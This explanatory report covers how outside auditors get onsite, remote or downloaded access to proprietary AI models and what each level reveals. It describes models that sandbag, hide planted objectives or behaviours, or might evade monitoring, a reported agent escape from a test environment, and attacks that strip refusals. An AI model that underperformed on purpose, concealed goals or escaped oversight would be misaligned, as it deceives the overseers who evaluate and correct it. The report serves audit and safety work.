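# Onsite access and gated downloads for auditing AI models owned by others

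## What an outside auditor can be given access to

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model, or of the practices of the company that built it, against criteria set in advance. Most of the strongest models are proprietary. Their developers keep them on their own servers and let everyone else use them through an API (application programming interface), which accepts inputs and returns outputs. An outside auditor often gets little more than that. Onsite access and gated downloads are two ways of giving more. With onsite access, the auditor works at the developer's premises and on its machines. With a gated download, the developer sends a copy of the model to approved recipients under a licence or contract. Remote interfaces that let an auditor analyse the inside of a model without taking a copy fall between the two.

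### Who audits, and who sets the terms

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the audited organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. The bodies that examine the most capable ("frontier") models do not fit neatly into these categories. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside auditors, though some decline payment, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

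The owner of a closed model sets the terms of access because nobody else has a copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this access as depending on the developer's discretion. METR lists nearly all of its evaluations as partnerships with the developer. The exceptions are models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so METR did not need to ask for access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, treats developers' discretion as sound practice and says its members may engage auditors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

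Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite trade secrets and privacy, and note that outsiders can use even an ordinary API to extract training data or train an imitation of the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors. But developers who control access can also choose their own auditors, a concern experts raised in a Reuters report that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

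### What there is to see inside a model

A toy model makes the terms concrete. Suppose it decides whether a chatbot should refuse a message. Input *a* is 1 if the message asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and 0 otherwise. Input *b* is 1 if the sender claims to be a doctor. The model computes

*h* = max(0, *w₁a* + *w₂b*) and *s* = *v* × *h*,

and refuses when the score *s* is 1 or more. Training has settled on *w₁* = 1, *w₂* = −0.8 and *v* = 2. These three numbers are the **weights**. Anyone who has them, and knows the formula, can run the model on any computer and change it at will.

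A plain request for pathogen advice gives *h* = 1 and *s* = 2, so the model refuses. If the user also claims to be a doctor, *h* drops to 0.2 and *s* to 0.4, so the model answers. The value *h* is an **activation**, a number that the model computes while turning a particular input into an output.

A **gradient** measures how strongly one quantity responds to a small change in another. Here the gradient of the score with respect to *b* is *v* × *w₂* = −1.6, so an auditor can see without guessing that the doctor claim is the input to try. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to adjust them. When both inputs are 1, the score rises by 2 for each unit added to *w₂*, so moving *w₂* from −0.8 to −0.3 raises the score to 1.4 and fixes the vulnerability.

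**Fine-tuning** is further training of this kind on new examples. It can also undo a safeguard. If it lowers *w₁* from 1 to 0.4, the plain request scores 0.8 and the model answers it. Auditors fine-tune a model in this way to learn what it could do if somebody removed its refusals. A **checkpoint** is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A checkpoint from before the refusal training might have *w₁* = 0.3 and *w₂* = 0, and would answer everyone.

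Frontier models have billions of weights, so nobody can find a flaw just by looking at them, as one can with the −0.8 in the toy example. An auditor needs software tools that require access to the weights, activations and gradients.

### Types of access

The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapts them and adds two of its own.

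With **black-box access**, the auditor chooses inputs and reads outputs. In the toy example, the auditor sees only "refuse" or "answer" and can find the hole only by thinking of the doctor claim. **Grey-box access** adds some internal values, such as output probabilities, some activations or, in the toy example, the score *s*. How much it adds varies widely. **White-box access** covers the whole model, so the auditor can read and use weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune. **De facto white-box access** lets the auditor run any white-box analysis indirectly but not copy the weights. **Contextual access**, also called "outside-the-box" access, covers documents, source code, training data, results of internal tests, and the staff who can explain them. It ranges from a short public summary of a model to the full record of its training and testing.

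The table summarizes how Casper and colleagues match tests to types of access. An "attack" here is an input, or a change to the model's internal values, designed to make the model fail.

| What the auditor can do | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run test sets; attack by hand, by automated search without gradients, or with attacks developed on another model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
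| Use output probabilities to guide attacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use gradients to guide attacks; attack the activations directly; trace the model's internal mechanisms; fine-tune | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review methods, training data and source code; aim tests at gaps in the developer's own | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copy the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Contextual access lets an auditor learn what the developer's own tests found and which shortcuts the developer took in training. Even full access to the model's weights does not reveal either.

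De facto white-box and white-box access differ in only one row, the copying of weights. In principle, a developer can therefore allow every test and keep the only copy of the weights. Building an interface that does this is harder, because some values reveal the weights. In the toy model, a grey-box auditor who sees scores of 2 and 0.4 can work out that *v* × *w₁* is 2 and *v* × *w₂* is −1.6, which is enough to build a model that behaves identically. Casper and colleagues call the design of interfaces that are both flexible and secure an open area of research.

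Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit and access to the entire training pipeline often unnecessary. With only black-box access, they argue, an auditor can attribute the results to the system beyond doubt, run the same test on any model whatever its design, and avoid handling proprietary code or data. They accept that an auditor can't learn about a developer's intentions or practices from such a test, and would add grey-box access or outside information where the question requires it. Their case study is a New York City law on automated hiring tools, which requires an independent bias audit before a tool's first use and every year after that, with a public summary. Casper and colleagues are instead concerned with rare failures that no standard test contains, and their case for deeper access is stronger for those failures.

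### How much the auditor sees, and where the model sits

How much of a model an auditor can see varies separately from where the model is held during the audit, though discussions of access often conflate the two. The auditor can connect remotely to the model on the developer's servers, travel to the developer's premises, or receive the weights on their own machines.

Remote access ranges from an ordinary API to an interface that offers de facto white-box access. The developer sees every request and can cut off the connection.

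Casper and colleagues propose onsite access for auditors who need to do unrestricted white-box work. The auditor uses the weights directly, with no interface restricting the analysis, and the secure room and its machines keep the weights from leaving. But working onsite does not guarantee direct access to the weights. After OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they could not query the main model involved. METR's staff inside Anthropic have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but according to NDTV they do not have access to the model's architecture. Both arrangements provide better contextual access than access to the model itself.

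A gated download gives the auditor full white-box access on its own machines. No technical barrier remains between the auditor and the weights, so the developer must rely on its choice of auditor and on the contract. The developer has to grant contextual access separately. Secure enclaves are hardware-protected areas of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. They are meant to let a developer put the weights on someone else's machine without handing them over.

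### Where the ideas came from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is the fullest early statement of the preference for remote access. Shevlane defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that prevents the user from using the system harmfully and from modifying or reproducing it to get around the controls. He reasoned that a model is both information, stored in a file that people can copy, and a tool that does things, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

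Shevlane argued that developers who can only choose which information to release have no good middle option. Microsoft researchers, for example, published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code that produces text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code, which gave them full use of the chatbot. Nobody can take back released information, and recipients can also pass it on.

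Shevlane was writing about users in general. Auditors are few, known by name and under contract, so onward sharing is less of a concern with them, but the inability to recall a model once it has been shared matters just as much. Shevlane also suggested that academics might use his scheme to run tests on the inner workings of private models remotely, an arrangement later named de facto white-box access.

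In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) replaced the choice between open and closed release with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman treated gating, the selection of who gets access, as a separate decision from whether to offer hosting, an API or a download, so a download can also be gated. Solaiman considered gating a download unreliable as a technical mechanism, because recipients can share credentials or the weights themselves, and the developer cannot fully monitor recipients. Solaiman still counted it as a guardrail because it makes sharing harder.

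*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what access outside researchers need, drawing on a classification of 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. It sorts access into sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and obtaining background material such as training data and earlier checkpoints. Of 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 relied on models to which the researchers had internal access. Only one of 18 academic papers did, while ten used open-source models and five used an API. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, relied on an API alone. The search began with the publications of five AI organisations, which skews the overall shares towards company work but is unlikely to explain the gap between company and academic papers.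 Seven interviewees, all with academic posts, said that lack of access determined which projects they could take on.

Their proposed remedy was a "research API" for trusted outsiders. It would show the raw scores behind each output, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available, offer sets of related models for comparison, and include more information about how the developer trained its models. They found plain sampling sufficient for many evaluations at the time, but their interviewees doubted it would remain so.

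### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) turned this work into a scale that developers and auditors can cite when they negotiate. It treats model access, information and time as separate axes and combines them into three levels, each of which includes what the level below it offers. The levels are intended to match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

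| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box API, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw chain-of-thought, and safety filters that the auditor can switch off | Outline of training data; system prompt; developer's assertions about its internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; responses of the safety filters | Tool configurations and run-time settings; detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
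| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; the filters themselves | Breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

A helpful-only version of a model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Chain-of-thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next piece of text. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities calculated from those scores. A loss function is the formula that defines what training penalises.

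Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step-changes or when a deployment decision depends on the result. They judge AL2 clearly feasible for developers. AL3 was still experimental, and they report that no outside auditor had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

Papers define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues allow it only from de facto white-box access upwards, although Casper co-wrote both papers. A developer that says it gave "grey-box access" may or may not have let the auditor fine-tune the model, and readers can tell only from a list of what the auditor could do.

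It is also unclear how far more access on one axis can make up for less on another. Charnock and colleagues write that the axes do not appear to be substitutes. For example, an auditor with only black-box access will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in a model), even with the full training data. But they also say that deeper model access can partly offset a short schedule. Goyal and colleagues, who also count the number of queries and the auditor's computing power as resources, find that more of one resource can sometimes make up for less of another, depending on the task.

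### What auditors ordinarily received in 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI stated that it gave access by default to models intended for the public or ready for production. It also provided helpful-only models and non-public information, under strict security, where an evaluation required them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside tests often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues record that the outside auditors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week, well under the 20 business days that even AL1 requires.

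METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, is typical of the access auditors get. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, along with the raw chain-of-thought, a set-up guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR's list of what it received does not include log-probabilities, activations, gradients or fine-tuning. This is roughly AL1 model access, with some contextual access through the questionnaire and the internal incidents OpenAI disclosed. METR called the evaluation an excellent step forward, but warned that later models might learn to evade the developer's monitoring. It said an auditor could not rule this out in a traditional pre-release test, because that requires deep access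 to internal systems.

In the autumn, AI companies began to change how much access they gave outside auditors. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for a first phase of embedded work. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

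## What deeper access lets an auditor find

An auditor can miss a real problem (a false negative) or report one that does not exist (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, because it can reveal dangerous capabilities that ordinary questions do not. They also expect more time and resources to reduce false positives, because auditors can then repeat their tests and interpret results with more context.

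Researchers check such expectations with auditing games. One group trains a model to have a specific flaw, and another group, which does not know what the flaw is, looks for it with a fixed set of tools. A tool is useful if the searchers succeed more often with it than without it. One limitation is that a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged by accident in training. Another is that researchers have mostly played these games on open models such as Meta's Llama, which are much weaker than the proprietary models that frontier auditors examine.

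### Searching for failures with gradients

An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs will make a model fail, or have a program guess. An auditor with access to gradients can instead specify a failure, such as answering a request that the model should refuse, and supply a starting input. Software then uses the gradients to calculate which changes to the input would bring the model closer to failing. The result is an input that produces the failure, which the auditor can confirm by running it on the ordinary model. Gradients therefore help almost entirely by reducing false negatives, the failures that an audit misses.

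Access to gradients helps a lot with image models. Casper and colleagues report that gradient-based attacks dominate there because an attacker can adjust each pixel by a tiny amount. Text is harder because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so gradient methods for language models rely on approximations. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive against language models, and that people writing prompts by hand have produced some of the most effective attacks. They still want auditors to have gradients because the two approaches find different failures. Gradient searches often produce apparent gibberish that nobody would think to try, whereas attacks written by people read like ordinary language.

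An auditor without access to a model's gradients can still try attacks developed on open models. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on open models. But if such an attack fails, the auditor learns very little, because an attack made for the closed model might have succeeded.

Gradients also let an auditor search for changes to a model's activations (its internal values) that make it fail. Such changes are easier to find than inputs that make it fail, so a model that withstands this search warrants more confidence than one that has only withstood a list of prompts. A failure found this way is weaker evidence of a problem, because there may be no real input that produces the activations that caused it, and an auditor who ignores this will report false positives.

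Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how effective input searches are on a language model. They used eight methods of "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge, to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They took eight checkpoints from each method and added one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65. The original model correctly answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. The best checkpoint from each method correctly answered between 24% and 32%, close to what guessing would give.

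They then tried five attacks that change only the input, two of them guided by gradients. The strongest restored between 1 and 14 percentage points, depending on the unlearning method. An auditor who used gradients only to write better prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone, but fine-tuning later showed that it was not.

### Reading activations

Tools for analysing activations translate the model's internal values on a set of prompts into something a person can use. A probe is a simple classifier that turns activations into a score, such as how dishonest a statement is. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features that people can label. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in sentences. In steering, the auditor instead alters the activations and watches how the answers change.

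In principle, these tools can reduce both kinds of error because they could show that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only check the model's answers for bias. With access to the model's internal activations, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

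Experiments have been less encouraging. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and growing sceptical whenever a conversation turned to specific AI legislation. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model, by a weaker or a stronger method, not to disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run.

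With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text, while a helper model supplies many varied texts to continue. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One makes the model write the user's next message, and the other fixes the opening words of the model's reply. Without the helper model, none of the three did better than ordinary chat.

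The five white-box tools helped only when the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker method of preventing disclosure. On those models, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the researchers had used example conversations and the weaker method, the tools made almost no difference. When they had used the stronger method, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with white-box tools than without them. On the hardest models, which combined example conversations with the stronger method, no tool, black-box or white-box, added more than 2.1 points.

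With one white-box tool, which steers the activations in a direction associated with honest answers, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The steering often produced false admissions of faults, which the agent then investigated. Other results were more favourable to white-box tools. On one model with the hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, though it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

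Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the agent, which often saw useful evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. They expect better agents to narrow the gap. Their results also suggest that an auditor should first ask for raw text completion and the ability to write the start of a reply. The three best tools need no internal values, but an ordinary chat interface supports none of them, so a developer could improve an audit considerably by granting these two kinds of access.

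*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger agent and found that tools for reading activations still did not help. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a coding error caused by misleading parameter names. They established what drove each behaviour by editing the prompt, running the model 30 times and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, Claude could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games.

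None of the three tools beat reading the transcript alone, and this held for two target models and three families of predicting model. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never described one as causing the other. Their output pointed the predictor to the right answer in some cases and misled it by about as much in others.

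Karvonen and colleagues do not conclude that the tools are worthless. The behaviours they tested were mostly simple, and anyone who could query the model could have checked them by running the edited prompt. Auditors turn to activations when no such check exists, for example to learn whether a model represented its own action as concealment. But such claims usually imply that the model would have acted differently without that representation, and the researchers want auditors to treat this implication as tentative until an experiment confirms it. They also recommend reporting what the transcript already showed separately from what only the tool revealed. Anthropic uses these tools in the safety reports it publishes with its models, so the company had no obvious interest in a negative result.

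The most serious mistakes occurred in a game about sandbagging, where a model performs below its true ability in a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), staff of the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into a red team and a blue team. The red team prepared five models. Two were trained to sandbag by imitating a much weaker model unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team had the weights and 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers, but in this phase it could not fine-tune the models or use gradients.

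The team classified one model out of five correctly. It rated all three harmless models as more than 90% likely to be sandbagging and recommended one of the two real sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. Most of these errors came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts, both black-box methods. A deception probe did better and gave clearly raised scores to the sandbagger the team had recommended. But the double negatives also set the probes off on other models, and the team had no way to tell which readings to trust, so it largely disregarded them and its access to the activations did not help.

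### Fine-tuning to reveal hidden capabilities

In a fine-tuning test, the auditor supplies training examples, gets back an altered model, and compares its scores with the original's. A large improvement after a small amount of training suggests that the original model already had the ability. The test mainly makes auditors less likely to miss abilities that a model has.

Permission to change the model has the clearest experimental support of any kind of deeper access. On the unlearned models described above, the best input attack restored at most 14 points, while attacks that changed the model restored between 31 and 47 points for seven of the eight unlearning methods. They restored only 8 points for the eighth method, but that method had also left the model barely able to write fluent text. Che and colleagues needed only short training runs on small amounts of text, so the attacks probably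 revived old knowledge rather than teaching it afresh.

An auditor should interpret such a score according to who can alter the model. If the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning, or if a thief obtains the weights, the score measures the danger directly. If outsiders can only send inputs, the score is a cautious estimate of what some undiscovered prompt might achieve. Che and colleagues tested this second use on 65 models. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of them, and matched or beat a set of unpublished attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. The estimate is therefore usually high enough, but an auditor who reports it as the model's actual behaviour behind an API will overstate the risk. All 65 models descend from one small Llama model, so these results may not hold for others.

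The second phase of the sandbagging game shows that time can also limit what an auditor finds. The blue team received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. To check a model on a test, it trained the model on a single correct solution, written by a stronger model, and looked for an unusual improvement. Its estimated probability that the broader of the two sandbaggers was underperforming rose from 25% to 96%, and it stopped suspecting one of the harmless models. But it withdrew its correct suspicion of the other sandbagger because it ran out of time to train that model on the one kind of test where the model underperformed. The team's final score was two out of five.

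Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that the missing training run would have raised that model's score by about 35 points. They also found that some errors would have been hard to avoid. Harmless models also improve with training, and one gained 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, which looked like sandbagging. Training a model on a task other than the one in question, or training it not to refuse, often failed to reveal anything.

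From this they separate two questions that auditors often confuse. The first is how much a model can do at most. Fine-tuning on the right task worked on every sandbagger, and for this question it does not matter whether the model improved because it stopped concealing an ability or because it learned a new one. That difference does matter for the second question, whether the model was concealing something, so the same improvement is ambiguous there. Most tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to answer the first question. The fine-tuning requires correct examples of the dangerous task itself, which may be hard to get.

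Black-box methods can catch some flawed models if the concealment is crude. In a practice round with simpler models, the same blue team used only transcripts and prompts, and it caught one of two sandbaggers and cleared all three harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent at Anthropic identified three models that had been trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and did not flag two harmless ones.

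An auditor can run such tests without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues cite an OpenAI API that lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5.

### What documents, data and staff add

Contextual access mostly helps the auditor decide where to look and what might explain a result. For example, if the people whose ratings shaped a model all came from one background, Casper and colleagues suggest that the auditor can look for the biases that this group would pass on. The developer's code and settings also save time, because setting up a fine-tuning run properly from scratch can take weeks or months.

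This kind of access can reduce both false negatives and false positives. Training data may show that a model had already seen the questions in a test, in which case a high score does not prove the ability being tested. In the sandbagging game, one of the harmless models was the small reference model that the blue team already knew to be safe, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model of that apparent size and rated it 95% likely to be sandbagging. The rules barred the team from finding out which model each of the five had started from, and one line of honest documentation would have corrected the error. But a dishonest developer could supply a false line, and an auditor who cannot check the records against the model has only the developer's word.

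*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports the best-known experiment in which auditors had both a model's weights and its training data. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored, and not to reveal that it did. Three of the four auditing teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth had only an API and failed. The experiment shows that the weights and training data together helped a great deal, but it doesn't show which of them mattered, because no team had only one.

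Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested AI agents, instead of human teams, on the same model. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic describes both its interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data as key to success, but does not give separate figures for each. Searching the data may also have been unusually easy, because Marks and colleagues had planted the objective partly through documents that described it, and training data would not contain such a description of an unintended flaw.

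### Why the finished model comes first

Cen and Alur give the main theoretical reason for not relying on data and documents alone. They argue that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the model's structure, the settings and the random starting values. The same is true of a given training procedure or untrained structure. These models may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor cannot tell how the released system behaves without examining the trained model itself.

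Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. Its data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it.

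Cen and Alur compare black-box auditing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. This is a strong argument for testing the finished model, but it does not favour black-box access over white-box access, because an auditor with the weights can test the finished model in every way a black-box auditor can. Their reasons for stopping at black-box access are practical, such as lower cost and the protection of trade secrets.

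Another of their points holds less well today. They say that the results of a black-box audit of an AI system are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice, whereas a company's human recruiters could misreport their preferences when an auditor tests them. This was false for the sandbaggers, which behaved one way under test and another way when the trigger was present. The guarantee still seems reasonable for the automated hiring tools that Cen and Alur had in mind, but it is much weaker for a model that can recognise a test, and frontier auditors are increasingly worried about such models.

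Cen and Alur propose deciding how much more access to grant by treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The parties first agree on what to presume about the system, who has to disprove it, and what rates of false positives and false negatives they will tolerate. The statistics then largely determine what evidence the auditor needs, and therefore what access. This works well for a bias audit, where the quantity to measure is known. Frontier audits do not seem ready for it, since Taylor and colleagues say that the ten models and one blue team in the auditing games are too few to estimate any error rate.

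### The least access for each question

The table matches common audit questions to the least access needed to answer them. An auditor can answer all of them without keeping a copy of the weights, as long as the developer provides an interface or a room where the necessary tools will run.

| Audit question | Least access | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the released system treat groups of people differently? | Black-box | Cases that the auditor's inputs do not cover |
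| Does the model have an undisclosed habit or loyalty? | Black-box, with raw text completion and control over the start of replies | Well-concealed behaviours; in the hardest cases of Sheshadri and colleagues no tool helped much |
| Why did the model behave as it did in one case? | Black-box, with enough queries to rerun edited prompts | Causes that no clean edit can isolate |
| Can users get past the safeguards? | Black-box to find examples; fine-tuning to estimate what the auditor has missed | The estimate can be too high and is occasionally too low |
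| Has the developer really removed a dangerous capability? | Fine-tuning through an API | Whether results from small open models carry over |
| Is the model underperforming in tests? | Fine-tuning on the same kind of task, plus reliable information on the model's origins | Harmless models also improve with training |
| Did the model represent its action as deceptive, or suspect a test? | Activations | Whether this influenced what it did; Karvonen and colleagues call such evidence suggestive |
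| Did training include test questions, or illegal or copyrighted material? | Contextual: the training data | How the material affected the finished model |
| Did the developer act on its own warnings? | Contextual: internal reports and staff | Whether the records are complete and honest |

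## How an onsite review is set up and secured

An onsite review should let an auditor take away findings but not the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer can give auditors access to more sensitive systems on site than remotely, because it can add physical controls to the technical ones. The paper also says that onsite work may put more of the developer's intellectual property at risk, because an auditor in the building comes across more information, some of it by accident.

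No standard procedure exists yet. The main current example is the protocol in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. Its six parts cover scope, a secure on-site environment, oversight and disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and publication. Transluce, a non-profit research lab and one of the four auditors, gives the terms it accepted under the protocol in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

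### Agreeing the scope

The auditor and the model's owner first agree which questions the auditor will investigate, with which systems and for how long. OpenAI offers its auditors model checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and talks with its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each auditor receives only what it and OpenAI agree the assessment needs.

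A narrow scope follows the security rule of least privilege, which gives people only the access their task requires. It limits how much a dishonest auditor, or a thief with an auditor's password, can reach. But auditors often need to follow evidence outside the scope. Transluce may ask for more access during its review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Charnock, Williams and colleagues instead want auditors to receive whatever they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

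Negotiation also takes time. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled that during the week he left, outside auditors were bargaining with the company over small improvements in access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest using contract templates, so that the parties don't have to draft each agreement from scratch, and having a company liaison coordinate the review.

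The agreed length of a review matters as much as the list of systems it covers. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach initially had two days at OpenAI, and the company then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A fixed period helps the developer plan its staff's time, but an auditor who finds something on the last afternoon needs another invitation to investigate it.

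### Screening the auditor's staff

The developer then checks the people the auditor proposes to send. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. AI companies worry that auditors will take secrets to competitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Charnock and colleagues warn in their January paper on access levels that people who examine several companies may inadvertently pass on knowledge of one company's systems.

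Another safeguard is a cooling-off period, which usually bars an auditor from working for a competitor for some time after the review. This is probably a heavy burden in AI safety, where a few companies employ many of the specialists, and it may discourage good people from auditing.

Screening also lets a developer reject a persistent critic and cite security as the reason. Mother Jones doubts that the assessments are independent, partly because OpenAI has the power to approve team members. Requiring developers to give written reasons for each refusal would make such a rejection harder to disguise.

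### Issuing devices and accounts

OpenAI will supply the devices and infrastructure that Transluce's staff use on site. It did the same in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA reports that the laptops "never left the premises".

When the developer issues the laptop, the developer knows what software is on it, and the auditor cannot take files home on it. The auditor's account determines what the laptop can reach. Charnock and colleagues list controls from other industries that a developer could adopt, including accounts that expire automatically, a ban on wireless connections by outside devices, and audit trails that record who connected, which files they opened and what they ran.

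Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, propose a more restricted laptop. It would have no USB port, printer output or monitor socket, and its operating system would do little except identify the user and connect to the developer's research system. Information could leave only through the screen and keyboard, a slow and error-prone route. The developer could also watch for unusual activity and lock the machine remotely.

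An experienced audit team has its own scripts, test sets and analysis software, but these security measures mean it needs the developer's permission to bring in each one. The developer's caution is reasonable, because a program that processes weights could also hide them in its output. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests, but any it has to rebuild inside OpenAI will take up part of a six-week pilot.

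### Entering the secure environment

OpenAI will give Transluce's staff a temporary workspace. In the summer pilot, the two visiting researchers had an escort. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also suggest keeping auditors physically apart from operations unrelated to the review, so they do not overhear product plans or see another team's work.

Such rules can also keep auditors away from employees who have something to tell them. If an employee approaches staff at Apollo Research, another of the four auditors, and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that auditors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

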